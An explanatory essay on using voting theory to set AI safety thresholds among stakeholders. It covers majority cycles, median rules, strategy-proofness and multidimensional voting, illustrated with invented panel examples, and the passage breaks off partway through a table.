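# Choosing AI safety thresholds among stakeholders when no majority is stable

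## What is being decided, and what a majority vote needs to settle it

An AI safety threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which a developer must meet further requirements or may not release its system. Governments write these thresholds into law, and AI companies write them into their safety policies. Whoever sets a threshold has to pick one value, or one combination of values, for everyone the decision affects, and those people seldom want the same one. A company that sells large models, a start-up with a single product, a regulator and a campaign group are likely to differ on how strict the tests should be and how many models should have to take them.

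Voting is a familiar way to settle disagreements, and social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, covers when a majority vote produces an answer. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the theory fits AI development well. Stakeholders have an interest in decisions throughout development, from whether to build a system for some purpose to what to train it for, but a small number of people currently make many of those decisions centrally.

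### Kinds of threshold

Thresholds differ in what they measure. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, work with four main kinds.

A training compute threshold is a limit set on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. As of August 2025, the EU AI Act used a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers have additional duties. A US executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

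A capability threshold refers to what a model can do, together with the safeguards that would make that capability tolerable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has one for AI that improves AI. This threshold is reached when an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor, o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. The example comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers.

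A risk threshold is defined directly in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The clearest examples come from older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may occur with a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers have so far specified only part of such a threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it is unclear what probability of that harm the company would accept. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that states its risk tolerance as severity multiplied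 by probability.

A red line marks a capability that no safeguard makes acceptable, though people also use the term in other senses. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed several red lines, which Schuett and colleagues list. One would rule out any AI system that can replicate or upgrade itself without people's explicit approval and help. Other labels vary too. For example, OpenAI has written of "risk thresholds" where other organisations would write "capability thresholds".

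Whatever a threshold measures, somebody has to test whether a model has reached it, and the tests can be more or less stringent. Stringency depends partly on how often models are tested. Naver, a South Korean internet company, specifies in its policy an evaluation every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, and Microsoft commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months. But Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve developers at 10% or less for commitment to a regular schedule. Stringency also depends on how hard evaluators work to draw out a dangerous capability, and how much safety margin they leave for what their tests may have missed.

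Coverage, meaning how many models must take the tests, is a separate choice, though choosing a compute threshold largely settles it. A participant in the public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey said that if the threshold is too low, too many models each year face extra scrutiny and reporting, and if it is too high, it becomes "a decorative measure".

### How far stakeholders disagree

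The survey is the most direct evidence of what people in the field want from thresholds. Schuett and colleagues, who work at the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran it in September and October 2024 and published the results in August 2025. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished. The questionnaire had 98 statements under 13 questions, all of them optional, and participants rated their agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

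Participants favoured having thresholds set by a panel of stakeholders that includes governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people (1.08 on average). They rejected having AI companies alone set them (−1.43, the lowest score in the survey) and disliked having companies start and governments take over later (−1.03). Governments alone scored higher, but still below zero (−0.42). Participants also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

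Such a panel would then have to agree on thresholds, and participants' views on these varied. They disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute (the average was 0.28 and the standard deviation 0.97, on a scale where the largest possible standard deviation is 2), and almost as much about whether a capability threshold should decide if development pauses. Expert opinion (0.63), precedents from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) received nearly equal, modest support as ways to justify a risk threshold. Participants opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), were neutral on average about two tiers (0.02) and gave limited support to more than two (0.50). When asked whether there should be at least two tiers of compute threshold, 13.7% said they did not know.

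Some of the division is between industry and everyone else. Participants from the private sector tended to disagree that compute thresholds should be used to select systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the rest tended to agree (0.79). The gap was about as wide on separate thresholds for open models, whose weights anyone can download (−0.42 against 0.52). Both groups thought that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, though industry's support was much weaker (0.50 against 1.33).

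These figures show that informed people disagree, and roughly what they disagree about, but they don't show how a vote would go. Nobody asked participants to name a value for a threshold or to rank rival proposals, and an average level of agreement doesn't show which of two proposals a majority would choose. The answers are also two years old, the private sector supplied only about a fifth of the sample, and Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative.

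Current practice is far from the panel that participants wanted. One of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied is whether the developer consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators where it is available, when it defines how much risk to tolerate. Eleven of the twelve developers scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and to information from industry forums, neither of which is public consultation. Executives tend to have final authority. At OpenAI, leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The reviewers read only the published policies, so a company that consults privately would get no credit, and they scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Still, careless drafting is unlikely to explain why nearly every developer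 scored zero.

Ziosi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the wider literature, writing that standards and guidance urge organisations to involve affected people, but that systematic methods for doing so remain limited or unused. They also note that in US aviation the regulator, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

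Two people can want different thresholds because one thinks a model is more dangerous than the other does. That is a disagreement about a fact, even if nobody can yet establish it. They can also agree on the danger, say a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident in a year, but disagree about whether the benefits of release are worth that chance. Further testing of the model would not end this disagreement, because it is about how much risk is worth bearing.

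Aviation separates the judgement about acceptable risk from the factual question fairly well. The figure of one in a billion per flight-hour expresses how much risk is acceptable, and engineers determine whether a given aircraft meets it. Capability thresholds combine the two because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they use capability as a proxy for risk. Someone who proposes a lower threshold may think the capability leads to harm more readily, or may simply tolerate less harm, and the proposal looks the same either way. On the factual question, survey participants agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that the limits of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). One person in the consultation complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

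Voting can also help settle factual disputes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) refers to a literature on "epistemic democracy", which treats a vote as a way of finding out what is true. The idea is that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they do not all make the same mistakes, a majority of many voters is more likely to be right than any one of them. This reasoning applies only when there is a correct answer. Disputes over values have no such answer, and most voting theory deals with these disputes, taking voters' preferences as given and working out what decision, if any, follows from them.

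In practice, a stakeholder's preferred threshold mixes the two. A group may want strict tests partly because it believes models are dangerous, and a convincing safety result could change its mind. The theory still applies to the preferences voters hold when they vote, after they have finished learning from each other and from the evidence.

### The majority relation and its cycles

Option x beats option y if more votes rank x above y than rank y above x. The majority relation lists the result for every pair of options. An option that beats each of the others is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied votes of this kind. If there is one, the majority preference is settled, because more votes will be for keeping that option than for replacing it with any other.

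The case for majority voting is strong when there are only two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that meets three conditions. It treats all votes alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind, so that if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins. Any other rule for choosing between two thresholds must therefore break at least one of these conditions, for instance by favouring the threshold already in force.

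With three or more options, there may be no Condorcet winner. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a paper on ranking AI agents, contains the smallest example. Three raters of equal weight rank three alternatives. The first ranks them a, b, c; the second b, c, a; the third c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, called a majority cycle. Cycles don't require this symmetry. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8.

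In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that limits what any alternative to majority voting can achieve. He asked for a rule that turns voters' rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into one collective ranking of all the options, without cycles. If every voter prefers A to B, so should the group. The group's choice between A and B should depend only on how voters rank those two, whatever they think of C. Arrow proved that only dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always prevail, meet all these conditions.

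Majority voting between pairs meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on cycles. For anyone who wants to aggregate rankings without dictators or vetoes, Conitzer and colleagues make the usual recommendation to drop a different condition and let opinions about C affect the choice between A and B. Cycles can also be avoided if the options lie on one scale and every voter likes an option less the further it lies from their own ideal, because the median voter's ideal is then a Condorcet winner. Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule can meet all his conditions for every possible set of rankings, so we need evidence to learn how often real votes fall outside the single-scale case and produce a cycle.

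### An example with three blocs and two thresholds

The following example and its numbers are invented. A panel has to set two thresholds together. Stringency runs from 0 (no tests) to 10 (the strictest tests), and coverage runs from 0 (no models) to 10 (all models). A proposal is a pair of numbers with stringency first, so (4,8) means fairly light tests for most models.

The panel has 100 votes, divided among three blocs that each vote together. Large developers hold 40 votes, and their ideal point, the combination they like best, is (2,8), meaning light tests that nearly everybody must take, including their smaller competitors. Public-interest groups hold 35 votes and want (8,8), strict tests for nearly everybody. Small developers hold 25 votes and want (5,2). They accept moderately strict tests as long as few models have to take them. The panel is considering three proposals, P at (4,8),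 Q at (7,6) and R at (4,4).

Each bloc prefers whichever proposal is nearer to its ideal point in straight-line distance. For large developers, Q is 5 steps away in stringency and 2 in coverage, so the distance is √(5² + 2²) = √29, or about 5.39. The same formula gives the other distances.

| Bloc | Votes | Ideal point | Distance to P (4,8) | Distance to Q (7,6) | Distance to R (4,4) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
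| Large developers | 40 | (2,8) | 2.00 | 5.39 | 4.47 | P, R, Q |
| Public-interest groups | 35 | (8,8) | 4.00 | 2.24 | 5.66 | Q, P, R |
| Small developers | 25 | (5,2) | 6.08 | 4.47 | 2.24 | R, Q, P |

Public-interest groups and small developers prefer Q to P, so Q beats P by 60 votes to 40. Large and small developers prefer R to Q, so R beats Q by 65 to 35. But large developers and public-interest groups prefer P to R, so P beats R by 75 to 25. Each proposal loses to one of the others, so none is a Condorcet winner. Whichever one the panel adopts, groups holding at least 60 of its 100 votes would prefer the proposal that beats it.

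No bloc has a majority alone and any two have one together, so the results would be the same if each bloc had a single vote. The three rankings then form the same pattern as those of the three raters above. How many votes each group should have is contentious, and Bachmann and colleagues think that such questions should themselves be decided democratically. Redistributing the votes would not remove this cycle, however, unless one bloc ended up with at least half of them.

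A change in how the blocs weigh coverage against stringency could produce a Condorcet winner. The distances above weight the two equally. Suppose large developers instead counted each step in coverage as one and a half steps in stringency. Their distance to R would rise to 6.32 and their distance to Q only to 5.83, so they would prefer Q to R. Q would then beat R by 75 to 25 and P by 60 to 40, making it the Condorcet winner even though the panel, its ideal points and the proposals were unchanged.

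## Voting on a single threshold

Suppose a statute already fixes coverage, so the panel decides only stringency. Large developers (40 votes) want a stringency of 2, small developers (25 votes) want 5, and public-interest groups (35 votes) want 8. As before, each bloc prefers whichever of two values is closer to its own.

These preferences are single-peaked, so each voter has one ideal value and, on either side of it, prefers closer values to more distant ones. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give an equivalent test: of any three values in order along the scale, no voter ranks the middle one last. The definition leaves open how a voter compares values on opposite sides of the ideal. For example, a large developer whose ideal is 2 might prefer 0 to 4 because tests are expensive, or 4 to 0 because an accident would damage the whole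 industry.

### Why the median wins

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting always has a winner when preferences are single-peaked on one scale. If the votes are ordered from the lowest ideal point to the highest, the winner is the ideal point of the middle vote, the median, written here as m.

If a rival value is below m, the middle voter prefers m, and so does everyone with a higher ideal, because m lies between the rival and their ideal. Together they have at least half the votes. If the rival is above m, the middle voter and everyone with a lower ideal prefer m, and they too have at least half the votes. Therefore no value can beat m, and with an odd number of votes m beats every other value.

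The panel has 100 votes, so the 50th and 51st are the two middle votes. Small developers hold both, which makes the median 5. A threshold of 5 beats any lower value by 60 votes to 40 and any higher value by 65 to 35. If the two middle votes belonged to different blocs, every value from one bloc's ideal to the other's would be unbeaten. This would happen if ten votes moved from small developers to large ones. Moving an eleventh vote would lower the threshold to 2.

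The smallest bloc gets the threshold it wants because its preference lies between those of the other two. How far apart the preferences are makes no difference, so if public-interest groups wanted 10 instead of 8, the median would still be 5. This is a drawback of the rule if the 35 votes for the highest threshold come from people who think a threshold of 5 is dangerous, since their votes count no more than those of 35 people who would slightly prefer 6.

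In return, the panel gets a stable decision. Elkind and colleagues prove that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the majority relation contains no cycles and is itself single-peaked. So of two values on the same side of the median, a majority prefers the one closer to the median. If someone on the panel proposes 9, an amendment to 7 passes, then one to 6 and one to 5, and after that every amendment fails.

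### Honest and exaggerated reports

The panel could skip the amendments by asking each bloc for its ideal point and adopting the median. Voters would not have to rank every possible value, because their ideal points are enough to identify the winner, as Conitzer (2014) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*.

Taking the median is also strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting their preference. Large developers would like a result below 5, but if they report 0, or any other value up to 5, the median stays at 5. If they report 7, it rises to 7, which is worse for them. Public-interest groups would like a result above 5, but reporting 10 changes nothing, and reporting 3 lowers the median to 3. Small developers already get their ideal threshold.

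Since each bloc controls many votes, the panel also needs protection against groups that misreport together. With single-peaked preferences on one scale, any strategy-proof rule also resists manipulation by groups, so the panel has this protection. In the example, the two dissatisfied blocs want to move the threshold in opposite directions, so no joint plan could please both.

Taking the average instead gives panel members who exaggerate an advantage over honest ones, although it may look fairer because every report counts. If all three blocs are honest, the average weighted by votes is 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.35 × 8 = 4.85. If large developers report 0 instead of 2, the average falls to 4.05, which is closer to what they want.

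The other groups can exaggerate too. If public-interest groups respond by reporting 10, the average rises to 4.75, and small developers can then bring it to exactly 5 by reporting 6. Then no group can gain by changing its report, since large developers can't go below 0 and public-interest groups can't go above 10. The panel ends up at the median, but the groups have reported 0, 6 and 10 when their true preferences are 2, 5 and 8. The reports would mislead a regulator who wanted to learn how strict each group thinks tests should be.

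*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) gives the general outcome of this contest. If voters know each other's preferences and weights and report at the same time, the outcome is unique, and most voters report one end of the scale or the other. The outcome is the median of a list that combines the blocs' ideal points with the running totals of their voting weights, counted from the bloc with the highest ideal. On the panel's scale of 0 to 10, the first 35% of the votes gives 3.5 and the first 60% gives 6. The median of 2, 3.5, 5, 6 and 8 is 5.

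The result matches the ordinary median here only by coincidence. If small developers wanted 3 instead of 5, the ordinary median would be 3, but strategic averaging would end at 3.5. Renault and Trannoy see such differences as a possible advantage of averaging. When one group gathers near each end of a scale, the median falls within the larger group, whereas averaging lets the smaller group pull the result toward its end. When they wrote, Ontario and Saskatchewan in Canada had something close to an averaging rule. Households there chose whether their property taxes would fund public or separate schools, so the overall split was an average of their choices, weighted by tax paid.

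### Medians with fixed votes

The median is one of a whole family of strategy-proof rules, which the economist Hervé Moulin described completely in 1980. His theorem concerns rules for single-peaked preferences on a known scale. It requires three properties, which *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) lists as anonymity, efficiency and strategy-proofness. Anonymity means that all votes count alike. Efficiency means that the rule never picks a value when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. A rule for n votes has all three properties if and only if it can be written as

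outcome = median(p₁, …, pₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where p₁ to pₙ are the ideal points that voters report and a₁ to aₙ₋₁ are values that someone fixes before the vote. The fixed values act as extra votes that never change, and economists call them phantom voters. They give nobody a new reason to lie, for the same reason as before: a voter can move the median only away from their own ideal. There is one phantom fewer than there are real votes, so a unanimous panel always gets what it wants, and the outcome never falls outside the range of reported ideals. Elkind and colleagues note that dropping the efficiency requirement, while still letting the outcome depend only on reported ideals, would allow two more phantoms. All of them could then stand at 6, for example, and the threshold would be 6 whatever anyone reported.

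The theorem would still apply if the panel could choose only from whole numbers or a short list of standard test packages. In *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, Weymark (2011) proves versions of it for any set of points on a line.

With 100 votes, the panel needs 99 phantoms. It can choose them by deciding what the threshold should be in the most polarised cases, where every vote is for either 0 or 10. It starts with the case of one vote for 10 and 99 for 0, then takes two votes for 10 and 98 for 0, and so on up to 99 votes for 10. The chosen threshold must never fall as the number of votes for 10 rises. Each chosen threshold is one phantom, and only one strategy-proof rule fits all 99.

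Different answers lead to very different rules. The table applies six of them to the three blocs' true ideals.

| Position of the 99 phantoms | Resulting rule | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at 0 and 49 at 10 | Ordinary median | 5 |
| 33 at 0 and 66 at 10 | Lowest value that is at or above the ideal of 67 votes | 8 |
| All at 10 | Highest ideal point (maximum) | 8 |
| All at 0 | Lowest ideal point (minimum) | 2 |
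| All at 6 | 6, unless all voters want less or all want more | 6 |
| Evenly spaced from 0.1 to 9.9 | Median with uniform phantoms | 5 |

Placing 66 phantoms at 10 produces a cautious rule. The threshold can fall to a given value only if at least 67 votes have ideals at or below it. In the example, 65 votes have ideals of 5 or less, which is two too few, so the threshold is 8. The maximum also gives 8 here but is much more sensitive to a single voter. If one member of a public-interest group wanted 10, the maximum would rise to 10, while the cautious rule would still give 8.

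Uniform phantoms give a minority influence in proportion to its size. If 35 votes want 10 and 65 want 0, the threshold is 3.5. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) reports that Freeman and colleagues proved this is the only strategy-proof rule for dividing a budget between two uses that is anonymous, continuous and proportional in this way. In the running example, the rule also gives the same outcome as strategic averaging, including 3.5 when small developers want 3. The panel could therefore reach the same compromise as averaging without anyone having to exaggerate.

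Moulin's theorem doesn't help a panel choose between these rules, since all of them are strategy-proof. Someone must decide where to put the phantoms, and the blocs have reason to disagree. If they already know each other's ideals, a proposal to replace the ordinary median with the cautious rule in effect replaces 5 with 8, and it loses by 65 votes to 35. A cautious rule is easier to adopt before the blocs know how everyone will vote. Otherwise, somebody with authority over the panel would have to impose it.

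### The strictest of several jurisdictions

A developer that sells the same model in several places can face something like the maximum rule even though nobody has adopted that rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A company that wants one reporting procedure for both states has to design it around the 72-hour deadline. California could extend its deadline to 30 days without changing what that company does.

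The comparison with a voting rule holds only while a single procedure is the developer's cheapest option. The maximum rule sets one value for everyone, but each state's law applies only within its jurisdiction. A developer could run a separate procedure for each state, or stop offering a model where the rules are strictest. It will do neither if the market is large and separate versions are expensive, but those conditions vary by business and can change.

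Two laws also can't always be ranked on a single scale of strictness. If one state required outside testers and another required a certain kind of test, meeting one requirement wouldn't guarantee meeting the other, and neither law would clearly be stricter. Reporting rules can conflict with a single scale too. A company that meets the shorter deadline still has to file a second report with a second office, and if the laws define an incident differently, it has to check each event against both definitions. The combined burden can then exceed what either state intended.

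Legislatures also don't report their ideal points. A state that wants strict rules may pass no law because New York's law already influences what companies do. Another may write its law partly to attract AI firms, or wait to see what Congress does, since a federal statute could replace the state rules with a single standard. The maximum is strategy-proof for voters who care only about the final threshold, but legislators also care about other things.

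### A proposal for AI thresholds

Bachmann and colleagues consider decisions to authorise an AI system for a particular use, such as filtering job applications. Stakeholders might consent to such a system only if tests show that its bias is low enough. So before development begins, they would agree on what to measure and what results the finished system must achieve. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based procedures for setting the numerical thresholds because the median limits the influence of outliers and strategic voting.

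The proposal doesn't specify where to place any phantoms or how many votes each stakeholder should have, and nobody has tested it on a real threshold. It also doesn't settle what happens if people disagree about whether the finished system has met the agreed threshold. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that this may need a separate collective decision. An ordinary majority vote can settle that question because it has only two answers.

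They create a difficulty by treating a threshold as the minimum a stakeholder requires before approving a system, which is different from an ideal point. If the three blocs' minimum requirements were 2, 5 and 8, a threshold of 5 would satisfy both groups of developers but leave public-interest groups opposed to release. Only the maximum, 8, would meet every bloc's requirement. A panel that adopts the median therefore accepts that the system may go ahead without the consent of stakeholders who hold almost half the votes.

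Bachmann and colleagues also say they have not seen anyone study how to choose the metrics and the thresholds at the same time, ideally with some guarantee of fairness between groups. Existing methods treat these as two tasks. Multi-winner voting, which elects a set of options instead of one, can pick the metrics, and a median can then set each threshold. But people's views on the two are likely to depend on each other. A group might accept a loose limit on bias if the system also has to pass a test of accuracy, and want a tight limit otherwise. It needs to know which metrics the panel will use before it can name its ideal limit, and how strict the limit will be before it can judge whether a metric is worth including.

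### When weak tests are worse than none

Everything so far depends on preferences being single-peaked. Conitzer thinks this assumption is more reasonable for numbers, such as the size of a budget, than for political candidates. Nobody disputes the order of numbers, while a left-to-right spectrum only approximates how candidates differ. But even when the options are numbers, some people's preferences may not be single-peaked.

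Consider three groups of equal size that have to choose between strict tests, weak tests and no tests.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict | None | Weak |
| B | None | Weak | Strict |
| C | Weak | Strict | None |

Group A believes that weak tests miss the real dangers and give false assurance, so it would rather have no tests, and no certificate, than weak ones. Group B wants as few tests as possible. Group C wants modest tests, but thinks strict ones are better than none.

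Groups A and C prefer strict tests to none, groups A and B prefer none to weak, and groups B and C prefer weak to strict. Each option therefore loses to another by two groups to one, although only group A ranks weak tests, the middle of the scale, last. Reordering the options would not make these preferences single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues show that when preferences are single-peaked, only the two options at the ends of the order can be anyone's last choice, and here all three options are some group's last choice.

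This cycle requires a mixture of preferences. If every voter had a least favourite level and liked other levels more the further they were from it, the panel would in effect be choosing between the two ends of the scale, and a majority vote could decide between them.

The same thing can happen to the original panel without any change in its ideal points. Suppose the choice is between stringency levels 0, 5 and 8, and public-interest groups regard 5 as weak enough to give false assurance. They still like 8 best, but now prefer 0 to 5. The other blocs keep their old preferences, so large developers rank the levels 0, 5, 8 and small developers rank them 5, 8, 0. Level 8 beats 0 by 60 votes to 40, and 5 beats 8 by 65 to 35, as before. But 0 now beats 5 by 75 to 25, which completes a cycle. The cycle would still occur if public-interest groups holding only 11 of the bloc's 35 votes preferred 0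 to 5, because 0 would then beat 5 by 51 to 49.

If the panel asked only for ideal points, the reports would still be 2, 5 and 8 and the median would still be 5, even though most of the panel would rather have no tests at all. Honest reporting might also stop being the best strategy. If public-interest groups also prefer 2 to 5, because lighter tests reassure fewer people, they can report 0 and bring the median down to 2. The median is strategy-proof only for single-peaked preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, discussed in a later section, dictatorship is the only rule that is strategy-proof for all preferences when three or more outcomes are possible.

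Whether such preferences are likely depends on what weak tests do. For anyone who cares only about safety, tests that catch some dangerous models and mislead nobody are better than no tests. A safety-minded voter would prefer no tests only if they believed that people will take fewer precautions when a model passes, and that this will do more harm than the tests prevent. This is plausible when buyers can't tell a demanding test from an easy one, or when passing an official test would protect a developer in court. It is much less plausible when the published results are detailed enough for outsiders to see what the tests missed.

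Developers can have similar preferences for commercial reasons. A large company might like no tests best but, if tests are coming anyway, prefer strict ones that smaller rivals can't afford. It would then rank no tests first, strict tests second and weak tests last. The middle option is last again, though the company's motive is unrelated to false assurance.

Economists know the pattern from public services that people can also buy privately, such as schools. A well-off family may like excellent public schools best, but if they are only average, it will pay for a private school and prefer not to be taxed for public ones. So it ranks high spending first, very low spending second and moderate spending last. Families that can't afford private schools may want moderate spending, and poorer families may want low spending because they need the money for other things. Low-income and high-income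 voters can then vote together against those in the middle. Brunner and Ross (2010) studied two California referendums on public spending and found that the decisive voter was in the fourth income decile, somewhat below the median. This fits a coalition of low-income and high-income voters, though we can't tell from it how those voters would have ranked other levels of spending.

The closest equivalent for AI is an organisation that can test models itself. A large hospital group might rely on official tests if they were strict. If the official tests were weak, it would have to run its own anyway, and might prefer having no official tests to a scheme that delays its purchases and adds nothing. People whom somebody else's model might harm can't buy private protection as a family can buy private schooling, so they have less reason to give up on a mediocre public scheme.

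Conitzer discusses two ways to restore single-peaked preferences and calls the merits of both debatable. One is to accept only single-peaked reports. This removes cycles from the ballots but forces some voters to misstate their preferences. Public-interest groups, for example, would do so if the panel made them rank 5 above 0. The other is to choose the options so that single-peaked preferences become likely. If the panel had to choose between only 5 and 8, no cycle could arise, and 5 would win by 65 votes to 35. But whoever removed 0 would have excluded an option that would beat 5 with 75 of the 100 votes.

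## Voting on several thresholds at once

A panel can seldom decide stringency and leave everything else fixed. Strict tests don't affect a developer whose models are exempt, so the stringency a group will accept tends to depend on coverage, and the panel ends up negotiating both. Safety policies also commonly have separate levels for different dangers, such as cyberattacks, AI systems that act autonomously and help with biological weapons. A panel that chose a stringency and a coverage for each of these three would be choosing six numbers. Its members could then trade, with one group accepting strict biological tests in return for lenient cyber tests.

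Each number adds a dimension to the space of possible proposals, and with two or more dimensions a majority vote usually has no winner. The running example has already produced one cycle, among P at (4,8), Q at (7,6) and R at (4,4), although each bloc prefers whatever is closer to its ideal point. A better shortlist can have a winner that still loses to proposals left off it. A compromise at (5,6) beats P by 60 votes to 40, Q by 65 to 35 and R by 75 to 25, so it is the Condorcet winner among these four proposals. But the panel could also consider other combinations of the two numbers, and some of those beat (5,6).

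### Indifference circles and win sets

Each bloc has an indifference circle, which is centered on its ideal point and passes through (5,6). The bloc is indifferent between all points on the circle, because they are equally far from its ideal, and it prefers every point inside to (5,6). The circles for large developers and public-interest groups have a radius of √13, or about 3.61, and the circle for small developers has a radius of 4. Any two blocs form a majority, so a proposal beats (5,6) if it lies inside at least two of the three circles.

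A point's win set is the set of all points that beat it. The win set of (5,6) has three narrow petals that meet at (5,6). Large developers and public-interest groups both prefer the points in one petal to (5,6). This petal stretches up to (5,10), where coverage is wider and stringency is about the same. Large and small developers both prefer the points in a second petal, which stretches towards (1.8,4.4), where tests are lighter and apply to fewer models. Public-interest groups and small developers both prefer the points in the third, which stretches towards (8.2,4.4), where tests are stricter and apply to fewer models.

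On a single scale, a majority can favour moving away from a given value in only one direction. Miller (2014) shows in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that in two dimensions, a point that loses to something on one side of it still beats everything in exactly the opposite direction. But there are many other directions, and different majorities can favour different ones.

### When a stable point exists

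A point is stable under majority rule if its win set is empty, and the core is the set of all such points. Whether a stable point exists can be determined from the median lines, which are lines with no more than half of the votes on either side. One median line in the example runs along coverage 8, through the ideal points of large developers and public-interest groups, with 25 votes below it and none above.

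If a proposal lies off a median line, moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to every voter on or beyond the line. With an odd number of voters, those voters are a majority, so the original proposal loses. The same argument applies to the three blocs, which behave like three voters. A stable point must therefore lie on every median line, and Miller shows that any such point is stable. In the example, the three lines that join pairs of ideal points are all median lines. They form a triangle, so no point lies on all three, and every combination of stringency and coverage loses to some other combination.

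In 1967 the economist Charles Plott expressed the condition as a symmetry among the voters. Suppose the number of voters is odd and no two have the same ideal point. A point is stable if it is one voter's ideal and the other voters can be paired so that each pair's ideals lie on a straight line through the point, on opposite sides of it. Each member of a pair then opposes any move the other wants. For three blocs, one bloc's ideal must lie on the straight line between the other two. Small developers, at (5,2), are six steps below the line between large developers and public-interest groups.

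If small developers wanted (5,8) instead, that point would be a Condorcet winner. But if they then lowered their preferred coverage slightly, to 7.9, both large and small developers would prefer (4.99,7.9) to (5,8), and no stable point would be left. Large developers could move from (2,8) to (0,8) and (5,8) would remain the Condorcet winner, because they would still be on the same line. A change in any other direction would break the symmetry, and with more voters, more pairs have to line up through the same point.

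A very large electorate doesn't relax the condition. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) extended it to voters spread continuously over the space in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*. For any cone with its tip at the stable point, the share of voters who would most like to move in a direction inside the cone must equal the share who would most like to move in the opposite directions.

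Miller points out that four voters always have a stable point. Suppose a regulator with an ideal point of (5,5) joined the panel and each of the four blocs had 25 votes. A majority would now need three blocs. The regulator would never vote to leave (5,5), so the other three would all have to agree on a replacement. They could not, because (5,5) lies inside the triangle formed by their ideal points, and any move from there takes at least one of them further from its ideal. The point is stable because a majority now requires, in effect, three-quarters of the votes, and this favours the newcomer. With six or more voters, a stable point again depends on an unlikely symmetry.

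Even then, (5,5) would not be a Condorcet winner, because it would tie 50 to 50 with (5,6), for example. A panel that started at (5,6) could not move to (5,5) in a single vote, but it could get there in several. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) proves that a stable point can be reached through a series of votes when there is an even number of voters, at least four, whose preferences depend on distance. The proof also requires that the stable point is the only one, lies away from the edge of the space and is nobody's ideal. The regulator's panel does not meet the last condition, since (5,5) is the regulator's ideal, but two votes are still enough. Large developers, small developers and the regulator support the first move, from (5,6) to (4.2,5.2). Public-interest groups, small developers and the regulator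 can then replace (4.2,5.2) with (5,5).

### Three votes from a compromise to no tests

Without a stable point, a series of votes can also lead the original panel to a result nobody wants. Suppose the three blocs start at (5,6) and vote three times, each time choosing between the current proposal and a new one. The table gives the distance from each proposal to each bloc's ideal point.

| Proposal | Large developers (40) | Public-interest groups (35) | Small developers (25) | Vote for the change |
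|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (5,6) | 3.61 | 3.61 | 4.00 | |
| First change: (5,9.5) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 7.50 | 75 to 25 |
| Second change: (10,5.5) | 8.38 | 3.20 | 6.10 | 60 to 40 |
| Third change: (0,0) | 8.25 | 11.31 | 5.39 | 65 to 35 |

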